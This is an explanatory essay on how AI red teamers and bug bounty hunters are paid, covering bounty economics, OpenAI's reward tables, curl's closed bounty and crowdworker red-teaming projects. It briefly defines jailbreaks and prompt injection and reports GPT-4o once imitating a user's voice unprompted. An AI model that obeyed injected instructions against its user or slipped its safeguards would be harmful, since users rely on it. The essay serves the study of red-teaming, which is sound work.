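# Paying AI red teamers by the value of what they find

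## Red teaming, bug bounties and payment by value

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures before others do. Armies and computer security firms used it long before AI developers did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

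An AI red teamer writes inputs for a model, reads the outputs, varies the inputs and records what works. One goal is to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. Where the model acts as an agent that reads web pages or e-mail, red teamers also try prompt injection, which hides instructions in that material to make the agent act against its user. The label now covers a much broader range of practices, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes some so automated that they are hard to distinguish from ordinary safety benchmarking. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) notes that red teamers work mostly inside large industry and government laboratories, with some in universities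 and consultancies. Others work for outside firms that test developers' systems under contract; *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes two of them.

A company can pay for this kind of work without hiring anyone by running a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report faults that meet published conditions. The practice grew out of hostility between software vendors and the independent researchers who found faults in their products, and it gave those researchers a legal alternative to publishing or selling what they found. Many schemes include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Software companies scale the reward to the severity of the fault, meaning how much harm it could do, so a bounty is already a rough form of payment by value. Whether this works for AI models depends on how well people can judge the value of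 a finding about a model.

### One report, from submission to payment

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a report moves through Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program, one of the largest bounty schemes. A researcher submits a report of a vulnerability, a specific fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to read other customers' records in a Google service. Google's security engineers triage incoming reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate, out of scope and worthless, and ranking the valid ones. They consider the quality of the report, the severity of the fault and its likely impact. Most reports go no further than triage. A good one can produce several bugs, because the reviewers pass each issue to the product team responsible for it.

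If one of those issues traces back to a problem already on file, the reviewers mark it as a duplicate. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) assumes that only the first valid report of a bug earns money, so a researcher who reports it second is paid nothing for the same work. If the bug is not a duplicate, Google's reviewers set the reward. A published table gives the maximum for each type and tier of bug, and the reviewers add bonuses or subtract penalties according to how easily an attacker could exploit it, what limits the attack has and how well the researcher documented it. In 2023 Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries this way.

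Triagers can reject a real finding. Oyama and colleagues cite the security firm GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys and saw the reports closed as "informative", meaning they were acknowledged but not paid for. The triagers had demanded proof of exploitation that GitGuardian could only have produced by carrying out an attack. Companies, meanwhile, receive large numbers of poor reports, many of them AI-generated. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, cited a 334% rise in its queue over three weeks. Platforms have responded by making reports harder or more expensive to submit. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until their first payment, and Cantina takes a deposit with each submission, which it keeps if the report is spam.

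### Four bases of pay

Payment by time is the simplest arrangement. A contractor earns an hourly wage for testing whether or not the model fails, so the developer bears the whole risk of a search that finds nothing. The contractor also has little financial reason to look for a serious flaw that might take a week to find, since looking for trivial ones pays the same.

A bounty pays for each accepted finding, which moves the risk of unproductive work to the searcher. Someone who works for fifty hours and has no result, or only a duplicate, earns nothing. The developer risks a large bill in a month when searchers submit many valid reports.

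In a contest, the organiser fixes the prize money beforehand and divides it by rank. The ranking might depend on who succeeds first or on who achieves the most breaks, meaning attacks that the judges accept as successful. The organiser knows the total cost in advance but may have to pay it even if the entrants are weak. Entrants risk finding nothing, and also risk losing to someone who does better. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) shows in a mathematical model that a single winner-takes-all prize gives the highest chance that someone finds the object of the search, though it is not always the best value for the organiser.

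The remaining basis for payment is measured improvement, where the developer uses the findings to strengthen the system, measures how much safer it has become, and pays in proportion. Payment then depends on a finding's marginal contribution, or how much it adds to what the developer already knows or has fixed. This comes closest to paying by value in the strict sense. It is also the harshest rule for the searcher, who can find a real problem and still earn almost nothing because it overlaps with earlier findings or because the developer used it poorly.

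### When searching pays

Except under hourly pay, a red teamer has to decide whether the gamble is worth taking. Let *B* be the reward, *p* the chance of winning it, *h* the hours the search will take and *w* the hourly wage available elsewhere. Searching pays if

*pB* ≥ *wh*.

Someone who could earn $100 an hour and expects to spend 50 hours trying for a $35,000 prize gives up $5,000 in wages, so she needs at least a 5,000/35,000, or about 14%, chance of winning to break even. A student who could earn $40 an hour needs only about 6%. The same offer can therefore attract beginners but not experienced professionals, unless the professionals' chances are higher by at least the same ratio as their wages.

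The condition concerns averages, but a searcher's actual earnings can fall well below the average. A searcher who makes five independent attempts, each with a 14% chance of success, works 250 hours and still has a 46% chance of earning nothing. People who depend on the income will want better odds than the formula gives, while others will accept worse odds for the reputation or for fun. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) lets the cost of searching be negative for people who enjoy it. For everyone else, the cost includes reading the code, building an environment for the attack and passing up other bounty programmes.

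Rivals lower *p*. In the basic model of Gersbach and colleagues, everyone who searches finds the fault with the same probability *q*, and the prize goes at random to one of those who found it. If *n* people search, each one's chance of being paid is (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)/*n*. If *q* is 20%, a lone searcher has a 20% chance of the prize, each of four has just under 15%, and each of five has a little over 13%. If all of them face the $5,000 cost above, the $35,000 prize supports four searchers but not a fifth, and there is a 41% chance that none of the four finds the fault. Inviting more people does not help, because they would expect to lose money by searching. Gersbach and colleagues prove more generally that even an unlimited crowd is not guaranteed to find the fault unless some of its members search at no cost to themselves.

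The same arithmetic applies to anti-spam rules. Suppose a platform requires a working demonstration that takes ten more hours. The cost rises to $6,000, the prize now supports only two searchers, and the chance of discovery drops to 36%. Oyama and colleagues derive a similar effect in a fuller model that also includes criminals looking for the same bugs. The criminals submit no reports, so they bear none of the extra cost. If the bounty stays fixed, stricter rules raise a company's profit only if its triage burden is heavy enough to outweigh the damage from bugs that criminals now find first.

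In practice nobody knows *p*. Wang and colleagues point out that a bounty hunter's pay depends partly on luck and on whether there is a bug to find. Every time the developer improves its safeguards, *p* falls, so the bounty becomes a worse offer if the reward stays the same. When reports stop coming in, it may be because the system has become secure or because people have stopped looking.

### How a model failure differs from a software bug

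*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term for what can go wrong with an AI system. It defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system, whether or not anyone acts with bad intent. A process built for software bugs handles flaws poorly, starting with the step where a triager tries to reproduce the report.

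A faulty program usually fails in the same way each time it gets the same input in the same state. A language model typically picks its words with some randomness, so the same input may produce a forbidden answer once and a refusal the next time. If a failure occurs in 2% of attempts, a triager who repeats the input 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it, and may reject an honest report. Over a million uses, the same failure would occur about 20,000 times. The price of a finding has to reflect this rate, and somebody has to pay for the repetitions that establish it. Developers also need to know exactly which system failed. They told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need the model, its version, the channel of access and the user's location, because one product name covers many versions and modes. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues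 surveyed collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

AI failures can be harder to repair than software bugs, which an engineer can often fix by changing a few lines. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, and how a developer should weigh robustness against accuracy and the resources a defence consumes. Further training or an added filter may make a failure rarer without removing it, and may also block legitimate requests. Findings are also hard to count without a discrete fix for each one. Google's reviewers treat two bugs as duplicates when both trace to one underlying problem, but two differently worded jailbreaks might exploit one weakness of a model or two, and often nobody can locate the weakness. A rule that pays per finding then rewards people for reporting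 one discovery as many.

Whether an answer does harm can depend on who receives it. An explanation of how a piece of malware spreads is routine reading for a security analyst and useful to a criminal, and the model produces the same text for both. Severity grades for software also have to account for attackers, but a software fault is a fault whoever finds it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw in a model involves normative choices about acceptable behaviour, on which people may disagree. A developer that sets a price for a flaw has already made those choices, and will not pay for a finding that only the red teamer considers a flaw.

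A flaw can also affect several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so the finder has to file with each company separately. Each developer's reward is likely to reflect the finding's value to that developer, which may be a small part of its value to everyone.

### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

The idea of bounties for AI predates current models. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, which came out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, dealt with criminal, military and political misuse of AI. It recommended adopting extensive red teaming from computer security, and asked who should run the exercises and what incentive they would have. An appendix titled "AI-Specific Exploit Bounties" only asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether vendors should offer rewards for faults specific to AI, and whether governments,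 charities or philanthropists could pay where a vendor would not, for instance for open-source software that no company sells.

Two years later Brundage, Avin and a larger group of co-authors recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that people outside a company had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. They thought a bounty might sometimes be worth paying even for a problem with no ready fix, since users benefit from accurate documentation of what a system gets wrong. They also warned that the analogy with software vulnerabilities was imperfect, that a badly specified bounty could draw people into the wrong work, and that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give much assurance. By July 2021 Twitter had offered bounties to researchers who could identify biases in its image-cropping algorithm,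 as Avin and colleagues reported that year.

The 2020 proposal also listed issues that anyone setting up such a scheme would have to address. The first was "setting compensation rates for different scales/severities of issues discovered". Brundage and colleagues did not suggest any rates.

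## Software bug bounties: how prices are set and what the money buys

Software companies have had to set the rates that Brundage and colleagues left open for AI. OpenAI, for example, has published prices for faults in its products since April 2023, when it offered from $200 for a low-severity finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one (OpenAI, 2023). The programme pays for ordinary security vulnerabilities, such as a fault that lets an attacker take over another person's ChatGPT account. It does not pay for jailbreaks because, according to OpenAI's rules, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate programme for reports of safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026).

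### From a severity grade to a price

Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty programme, publishes a taxonomy that assigns a priority to each common type of vulnerability, and most reports get their initial grade from it. OpenAI can then raise or lower the grade and the reward at its sole discretion, based on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. It promises a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgrades. Findings in the lowest class, "informational", earn nothing. In the programme's early years, the reward range for most vulnerabilities was $200 to $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000 for exceptional cases.

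That maximum was unremarkable. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* compared it with the top rewards at Okta and Netflix, and noted that Tesla and Sophos offered more. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 for what its *Security on the path to AGI* calls "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". It also began paying temporary bonuses for certain types of flaw. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), an early one paid $400 to $13,000 for access-control flaws, double the usual range.

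A company's discretion over what to pay matters more than the maximum it offers. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a fault that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding, worth up to $100,000 before bonuses. It also reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let them read private chats. The two faults may differ in how easy they are to exploit, but a researcher planning her time can't reliably predict which price she will get.

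### One payout, step by step

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a new price list for its bug bounty. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the middle of the range for a bug graded medium, high or critical is now, on average, over four times what it was before. The base reward for a critical vulnerability in a core product is now up to $30,000, and the maximum base for exceptional critical findings is still $100,000. OpenAI multiplies the base by up to three bonuses, which depend on the quality of the report, the researcher's standing in a five-tier loyalty scheme and whether the fault is in something OpenAI currently wants tested, such as a new feature.

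OpenAI's largest worked example is an exceptional vulnerability in a recent ChatGPT feature, well documented by a researcher in the top loyalty tier:

| Step | Factor | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base reward | | $100,000 |
| Recent feature | × 1.30 | $130,000 |
| High-quality report | × 1.15 | $149,500 |
| Top loyalty tier | × 1.15 | $171,925 |

Punto Informatico reports the first two factors and the final sum, from which the loyalty factor can be calculated by division. The bonuses compound. If OpenAI had added the three percentages instead, the total would have been $160,000.

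The same three factors explain another of OpenAI's examples. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for a fault that gives an attacker control of a ChatGPT account in one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Dividing the new reward by the three factors gives a base of $30,000, the new maximum for a critical finding. That base is about 4.6 times the old reward, and the bonuses multiply it by a further 1.7. Clubic notes that both examples are illustrations and that OpenAI has not paid these sums.

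Only part of this formula pays for the fault itself. The quality bonus pays for saved labour, since a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. Because the bonus is a percentage, it encourages good demonstrations of severe bugs much more than of minor ones. It is worth $30 on a $200 base and $4,500 on a $30,000 base, which would justify 45 extra hours for someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. The loyalty bonus pays experienced researchers to keep returning to OpenAI when they could be searching another company's products. It has nothing to do with the value of the finding, so two people could submit identical reports and receive different sums.

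The bonus for new features is harder to explain, because new code has had less scrutiny and its bugs should be easier to find. It probably exists because criminals can find those bugs more easily too, so an early report prevents more harm.

OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and offered to make up the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. The company pays more this way for findings it already has, but researchers who expect prices to rise have less reason to hold back reports.

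### The ceiling and the average

The published maximum says little about typical earnings. In the programme's first days, Fortune (2023) found that most rewards were between $200 and $300, and a single payment of $6,500 made up more than a third of all the money paid. Later counts show how the programme developed:

| Date | Findings rewarded so far | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
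| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | about $786 |
| March 2025 | 209 | not given |
| End of March 2026 | 417 | $590.95 over three months |

The first two rows come from Fortune and The Record, and the third comes from eWeek. The last comes from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, written a year after the maximum reached $100,000. The maximum was then about 170 times the average. That average predates the November 2026 price list, which should raise it considerably.

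At $590.95 per accepted finding, someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere breaks even only if she averages less than six hours per finding, including time spent on failed searches. For a student who could earn $40 an hour, the limit is almost 15 hours. Few people manage even one finding. The Record reported that more than 4,500 researchers had signed up by the time the programme had accepted 50 vulnerabilities, or about one for every 90 researchers.

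The table also gives a rough test of whether the higher maximum brought in more findings. OpenAI rewarded about seven findings a month between June 2023 and March 2025, and about 17 a month in the year after it raised the maximum to $100,000. The higher maximum may not be the cause, because OpenAI also released many new products that year, each with new code to search, and most researchers were working for much the same prices as before. The reward for a one-click account takeover, for example, was apparently still $6,500 until November 2026.

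### Bounties compared with salaries

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) asked whether a company gets more for its money from a bounty programme or from hiring another employee. They collected three years of records from the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Chrome spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties, and Firefox spent about $570,000 on 190. Outside researchers accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

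This averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox over the period. Finifter and colleagues estimated that a full-time browser security engineer would cost about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary plus 50% for overheads. For roughly the price of one engineer, each company got about a quarter of its published fixes, far more than one person could be expected to find. A later study, *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020), put the average yearly cost of running a programme below that of hiring two more software engineers.

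These comparisons make bounties look somewhat better than they are. A company that pays a bounty still needs its own engineers to read every submission, reproduce the good ones and write the fixes. It also can't assign bounty hunters to the work it most needs, as it can with employees, because they choose where to look. Bounties are still cheap, because so many people are willing to put in hours that may earn them nothing.

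Firefox paid a flat $3,000 per vulnerability. Chrome paid much less for most findings, about $1,160 on average, but offered far larger rewards for a few. Finifter and colleagues judged Chrome's approach more successful at attracting participants, even though the expected payment was lower. OpenAI's price list similarly combines a conspicuous maximum with modest ordinary rewards.

### Why reports thin out, and what higher prices do

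*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied public programmes on HackerOne, another large bounty platform. It found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly with each one found, and that companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. For example, if each new bug takes twice as long to find as the last, a company that pays $500 for the first must offer $16,000 for the sixth to keep the researcher's hourly earnings constant, even if the sixth is no more dangerous.

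Researchers therefore do better by moving to newly opened programmes, where the easy bugs are still available. A company wants as many researchers as possible, since different people notice different things, but each new one makes the programme less attractive to those already in it. OpenAI's campaigns for new features seem to ease this problem by creating a fresh supply of easy bugs inside an old programme, which may keep people who would otherwise leave.

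How well money retains researchers depends on the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of reports rises when rewards rise by 1%. Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated it from HackerOne's data in *Hacking for Good*. Comparing companies directly would mislead, because a company with secure software may have to pay more and still receive few reports. They therefore used instrumental variables, a statistical method that isolates differences in reward unrelated to how hard the bugs are to find. Their estimate for the median programme was between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling the reward would bring in only 7% to 15% more valid reports. They concluded that money is not most bounty hunters' main motivation. They also found that as programmes age, they receive fewer valid reports.

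OpenAI's price list of November 2026 roughly quadrupled the middle of its reward ranges. With an elasticity of that size, the increase would bring 15% to 32% more valid reports and make the total bill about five times as high. The estimate is best suited to much smaller price changes. Still, if OpenAI only wanted more reports, this would be an expensive way to get them.

A company might instead want more valuable bugs, and the evidence that higher rewards bring them in is more favourable. In July 2024 Google raised rewards by up to 200% for the highest-impact tier of its Vulnerability Rewards Program. Wang and colleagues compared submissions before and after, and found that the number of high-value bugs went up. Some came from veterans of the programme who had shifted to the better-paid targets, and others from strong researchers who were new to it.

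The two studies can be reconciled because they looked at different groups. Sridhar and Ng counted all valid reports, most of which concern minor faults, and many of the people who submit those would do so for very little money. Wang and colleagues looked at the top of the scale, where the searchers are skilled and have other offers. Part of the effect there comes from veterans moving from one Google product to another, which helps the second product and may hurt the first. That shift is still useful to a company that knows which of its products matter most.

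### Second place earns nothing

OpenAI promises credit only to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in its code or configuration. Most bounties have some version of this rule. Without it, a researcher could share a finding with friends, and each of them could collect a reward for reporting it.

Easy bugs produce the most unpaid work. If four people search for a bug and each has a 20% chance of finding it, about a quarter of successful searches will earn nothing because somebody else was first. If ten people search for an easier bug and each has a 50% chance of finding it, five will find it on average but only one will be paid, so about four-fifths of successful searches will earn nothing.

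OpenAI forbids researchers to disclose a vulnerability until its security team gives permission, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. The rule protects users while engineers prepare a fix, but it also means that a researcher cannot check whether someone has already reported the problem she is working on.

The rule also discourages the careful reports that the bonus is meant to reward. Someone who has found a fault can submit it at once or keep working on a demonstration that adds 15% to the reward. Even ignoring the extra work, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that a rival reports the fault in the meantime is below 13%. Waiting is probably safe for an obscure fault, but it may well not be for an obvious one in a newly released feature, where OpenAI pays its highest bonus and many people are looking.

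Duplicate reports help a company judge how easy a fault is to find. If several people find the same fault within days, a criminal could probably find it too, so the repair becomes more urgent. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, used rediscovery to measure how hard a vulnerability is to find. They argued that the value of a report depends on the chance that an attacker would have found the fault before the company's own staff repaired it. Severity grades don't account for that chance. A severe bug that nobody else would have found for ten years may be worth less to the company than a moderate one that criminals would have found within a week.

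In Atefi and colleagues' data from Chrome and Firefox, outside researchers and internal teams tended to find different types of vulnerability, so the outsiders added to what staff would have found anyway. The vulnerabilities that attackers exploited differed from what either group tended to find, and Atefi and colleagues recommended stronger incentives to look for those.

Automated tools are likely to produce more duplicates. The calculation above assumes that people search independently, so a larger crowd finds more. If ten people run the same AI model over the same code, they may all find the same fault or all miss it. They share the chance of a single reward, and the company gains little from having ten searchers instead of one. The company can also run the model itself. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test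 fixes, under the name Defense Factory. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a further internal exercise in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use the same models. Bounty hunters should increasingly be left with the bugs the models miss, which are harder to find and would justify higher prices.

### Cheap reports and the end of curl's bounty

AI also made it much easier to write a report about a bug that does not exist. The problem was more visible than most at curl, a free program that many other systems use to transfer data, because only seven people handle its security reports. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (July 2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% of that year's submissions were what he called AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Each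 report occupied three or four of the team for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours.

According to Clubic, curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving a growing number of unreliable reports. Stenberg says the scheme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg hoped that ending payments would remove the incentive to submit poorly researched claims.

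By his figures, each report took at least an hour and a half of the team's combined time and one in 20 was genuine, so curl was spending at least 30 hours of triage on each real vulnerability. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would have been at least ten hours. The average reward was about $1,150, so at a professional wage, triage had come to cost more than the bounty.

The trouble came more from unchecked output than from automation itself. In the autumn of 2025 Stenberg also wrote about a researcher, Joshua Rogers, who had used AI tools to examine curl's code and sent in a long list of possible faults. The project made about 50 fixes as a result. The bugs were real, though most had no security consequences. A company that banned AI-assisted reports would lose findings like these.

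SecurityWeek reported that Google was also restructuring its rewards in 2026 to focus on complex memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are faults in how a program handles memory. Google also temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software. Paying more for complex faults makes sense if tools now find simple ones cheaply. Suspending these reports is a blunter measure because it turns away good reports as well as bad ones.

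### Making bad reports unprofitable

The condition that determines when searching is worthwhile also explains why people send in guesses. If a report takes almost no effort to write, it is worth sending whenever there is any chance of a reward. A generated report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 to its sender, so someone who sends a thousand of them can expect $5,000. Higher bounties make this worse, since a 1% chance of earning $30,000 is worth $300.

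A deposit like Cantina's changes this calculation. If the platform keeps the deposit whenever a guess fails, anything over about $5 makes the $500 guess unprofitable. An honest researcher gets her money back and loses little. The deposit for the $30,000 bounty would have to exceed $300, a serious obstacle for a student or someone in a poor country. The method also depends on triagers being able to tell an honest mistake from spam, and GitGuardian's experience with its leaked keys suggests they sometimes cannot.

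Reputation-based limits, such as Immunefi's cap of one report a day for newcomers, restrict how many reports a researcher can submit without charging for them. Each guess remains as profitable as before, so the limits work only if opening new accounts is difficult. They barely affect established researchers, but a beginner with two good findings on the same day has to hold one back and risk someone else reporting it first.

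Proof requirements make senders do work that is hard to fake. OpenAI takes a milder approach and pays 15% extra for a demonstration. According to Clubic, the company stresses how much reproducible demonstrations help its engineers and does not present its new price list as a response to AI-written reports. The bonus rewards good reports but does little to discourage bad ones, because someone who submits guesses can forgo the 15% and still hope for the base reward.

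There is little evidence on how well any of these measures work. Oyama and colleagues' model weighs the burden of triage against the bugs lost to criminals. Curl had a good case for stricter rules by that test, because seven people were reading 20 reports for each real one. A company with a large security team and more valuable data might reasonably accept a much worse ratio.

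## Hourly pay and bonuses for contracted red teamers

A developer can avoid large numbers of bad reports by choosing its own red teamers and paying them by the hour. Submitting many guesses doesn't raise their pay, and they are still paid for time spent on a finding that turns out to be a duplicate. They can also share findings with each other without losing a reward.

With hourly pay, the developer bears the risk of unsuccessful searches, usually more cheaply than an individual could. A company that pays for dozens of searches a year can treat the failures as an ordinary expense. To attract people who depend on the income, a prize has to pay more on average than the wage.

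### Invited experts

OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, including lawyers, teachers, risk analysts and security researchers. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 earned that much, OpenAI paid them between $50,000 and $200,000 in total.

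*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company often gives red teamers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. The red teamers record their prompts and the model's responses, grade the risk and explain the grade. While testing GPT-4o, red teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. This happened without an attacker, and a price list written beforehand would probably not have included such a flaw.

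OpenAI also turns red teamers' prompts into automated tests that it can run on later models. These tests can show whether an update has weakened a refusal, so even a prompt that the model correctly refuses is useful, although a bounty would pay nothing for it.

The method is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to use it on a large scale. It also makes red teamers dependent on the developer for their next contract. OpenAI also hires outside firms, and Sherwood News reported that it paid one, Haize Labs, to test GPT-4o. The firm's chief executive said that models need testers with no conflict of interest. Hourly pay doesn't give testers a reason to exaggerate their findings, though it may make them want to stay on good terms with the client.

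### Rates and terms in 2025 and 2026

Advertised rates are still close to what OpenAI paid red teamers for GPT-4. In late 2025 Trajectory Labs offered $50 to $80 an hour for a two-month, full-time contract to test a leading laboratory's unreleased products, or $16,000 to $25,600 for 320 hours. At the average bounty OpenAI was paying in early 2026, a bounty hunter would need 27 to 43 accepted findings to earn as much.

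Many of the 2026 listings come from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) offers red teamers $50 to $111 an hour. *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 and requires at least five years of relevant professional experience. The red teamer is an independent contractor who is paid weekly and chooses her own hours, but Mercor can shorten or end the project "depending on needs and performance".

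Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* role is closer to an ordinary job. It pays $60 to $90 an hour for about 35 hours a week, and a staffing company acts as the legal employer and administers benefits. Each task takes one or two days, and the red teamer must document every weakness with evidence and reproducible steps. When applications closed, Mercor directed candidates to a standing pool of machine learning experts, who may wait several months for an offer.

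Neither red-teaming role has an advertised bonus for finding flaws, but both have one for recruiting a colleague, worth up to $340 for the contractor and $1,440 for the employee.

Some contracts pay by the task instead of by the hour. Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026), a listing for cybersecurity experts, offers $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task. Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere earns more than that rate if a task takes less than about 18 hours and less if it takes 30, so she has a reason to finish quickly.

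### What crowdworkers did for a dollar or two

Earlier projects relied on crowdworkers, who do short tasks for small payments through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anthropic recruited 324 of them for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The 307 from Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations in which they tried to make a model behave badly. They could finish at least two sets an hour, enough to earn California's minimum wage of $15. The other 17 came from the freelance site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Neither group's pay depended on whether an attack succeeded.

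Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks this way, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people. Some workers reused a single sentence and changed a word or two each time, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which drew on the same two websites, also notes that paying by task encouraged quicker conversations. No one tested whether the models could write harmful code, although they had learned from code, and Anthropic's staff informally found types of attack that worked but were missing from the collection.

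The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack. Engineers' time and computing raised the project's total cost at least tenfold, so Anthropic could have doubled the workers' pay while adding at most 10% to the total.

A bonus for successful attacks would have caused disputes, because many payments would have depended on who judged the attack. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers judge 1,000 of the conversations and measured how far the reviewers and the original attacker agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.32 when they graded success in five steps and 0.49 when the grades were reduced to yes or no.

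### Bonuses for fooling a model

Success is easier to judge when a question has a right answer. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to write statements about a short passage. A language model then classified each statement as true, false or neither, given the passage. Workers had five attempts to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds. They earned a standard rate, which rose as the model improved, and a bonus for each model error that other people confirmed.

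Without the checkers, workers could have earned bonuses by mislabelling their own statements. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 30% of the examples, but checkers confirmed a model error on only 18%. In the second round, the figures were 17% and 8%, so checkers did not confirm about half of the apparent successes.

Fooling the model also became harder, with the average number of attempts per passage rising from 3.4 to 6.4 between the first two rounds. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform that continued this kind of data collection, puts the cost of writing and checking an example for *Adversarial NLI* at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two earlier datasets in which nobody had to fool a model. Only about one example in ten contained a confirmed model error, so each error cost roughly $10.

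The effect on variety is less clear. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will try many kinds of reasoning at first and then converge on those that a particular model handles badly. Numbers appeared in 30% of the first round's statements, against 4% to 9% in earlier datasets, and the first model seemed weak on numbers. However, Nie and colleagues attribute the pattern to the passages, which came from Wikipedia and were full of dates. When they added news, fiction and other sources in the third round, the share fell to 15%.

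Kiela and colleagues found that task design could improve variety. In a Dynabench project on whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more diverse sentences than those who wrote their own from scratch. *DynaSent* (2020) reports that this project paid a bonus of $0.30 for each confirmed error. For hate speech, Dynabench hired and trained analysts because the subject was too complex for crowdworkers.

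AI models have since taken over much of the repetitive work. An early example, *Models in the Loop* (2021), gave some of its 1,931 crowdworkers an AI assistant that could generate questions for them. By 2024, according to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI had people write an initial set of prompts and used a model to produce many more. People are now hired for the work this process leaves out. Mercor says its red teamers succeed when they find "vulnerabilities automated tests miss", give clients reproducible results and test more scenarios.

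### When a bonus makes the work worse

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why an employer might prefer to pay no bonus, even when it can measure part of the work well. Suppose a red teamer divides her time between searching for breaches, which the developer can count, and covering unpromising areas, writing careful reports and documenting searches that found nothing, which are all harder to measure. Under a flat hourly wage, she earns the same whichever she does, so she can follow the developer's priorities. If the developer adds a bonus for each breach, an hour of searching in the easiest area pays more than an hour of anything else.

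In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the worker minds how much she works in total, but not how she divides that work between tasks. Any bonus for the measurable task, however small, then leads her to put all her effort into that task. If the project is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract is a fixed wage. This result holds even if she doesn't mind risk, but it assumes she would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, because she gets some satisfaction from it or would be bored doing nothing.

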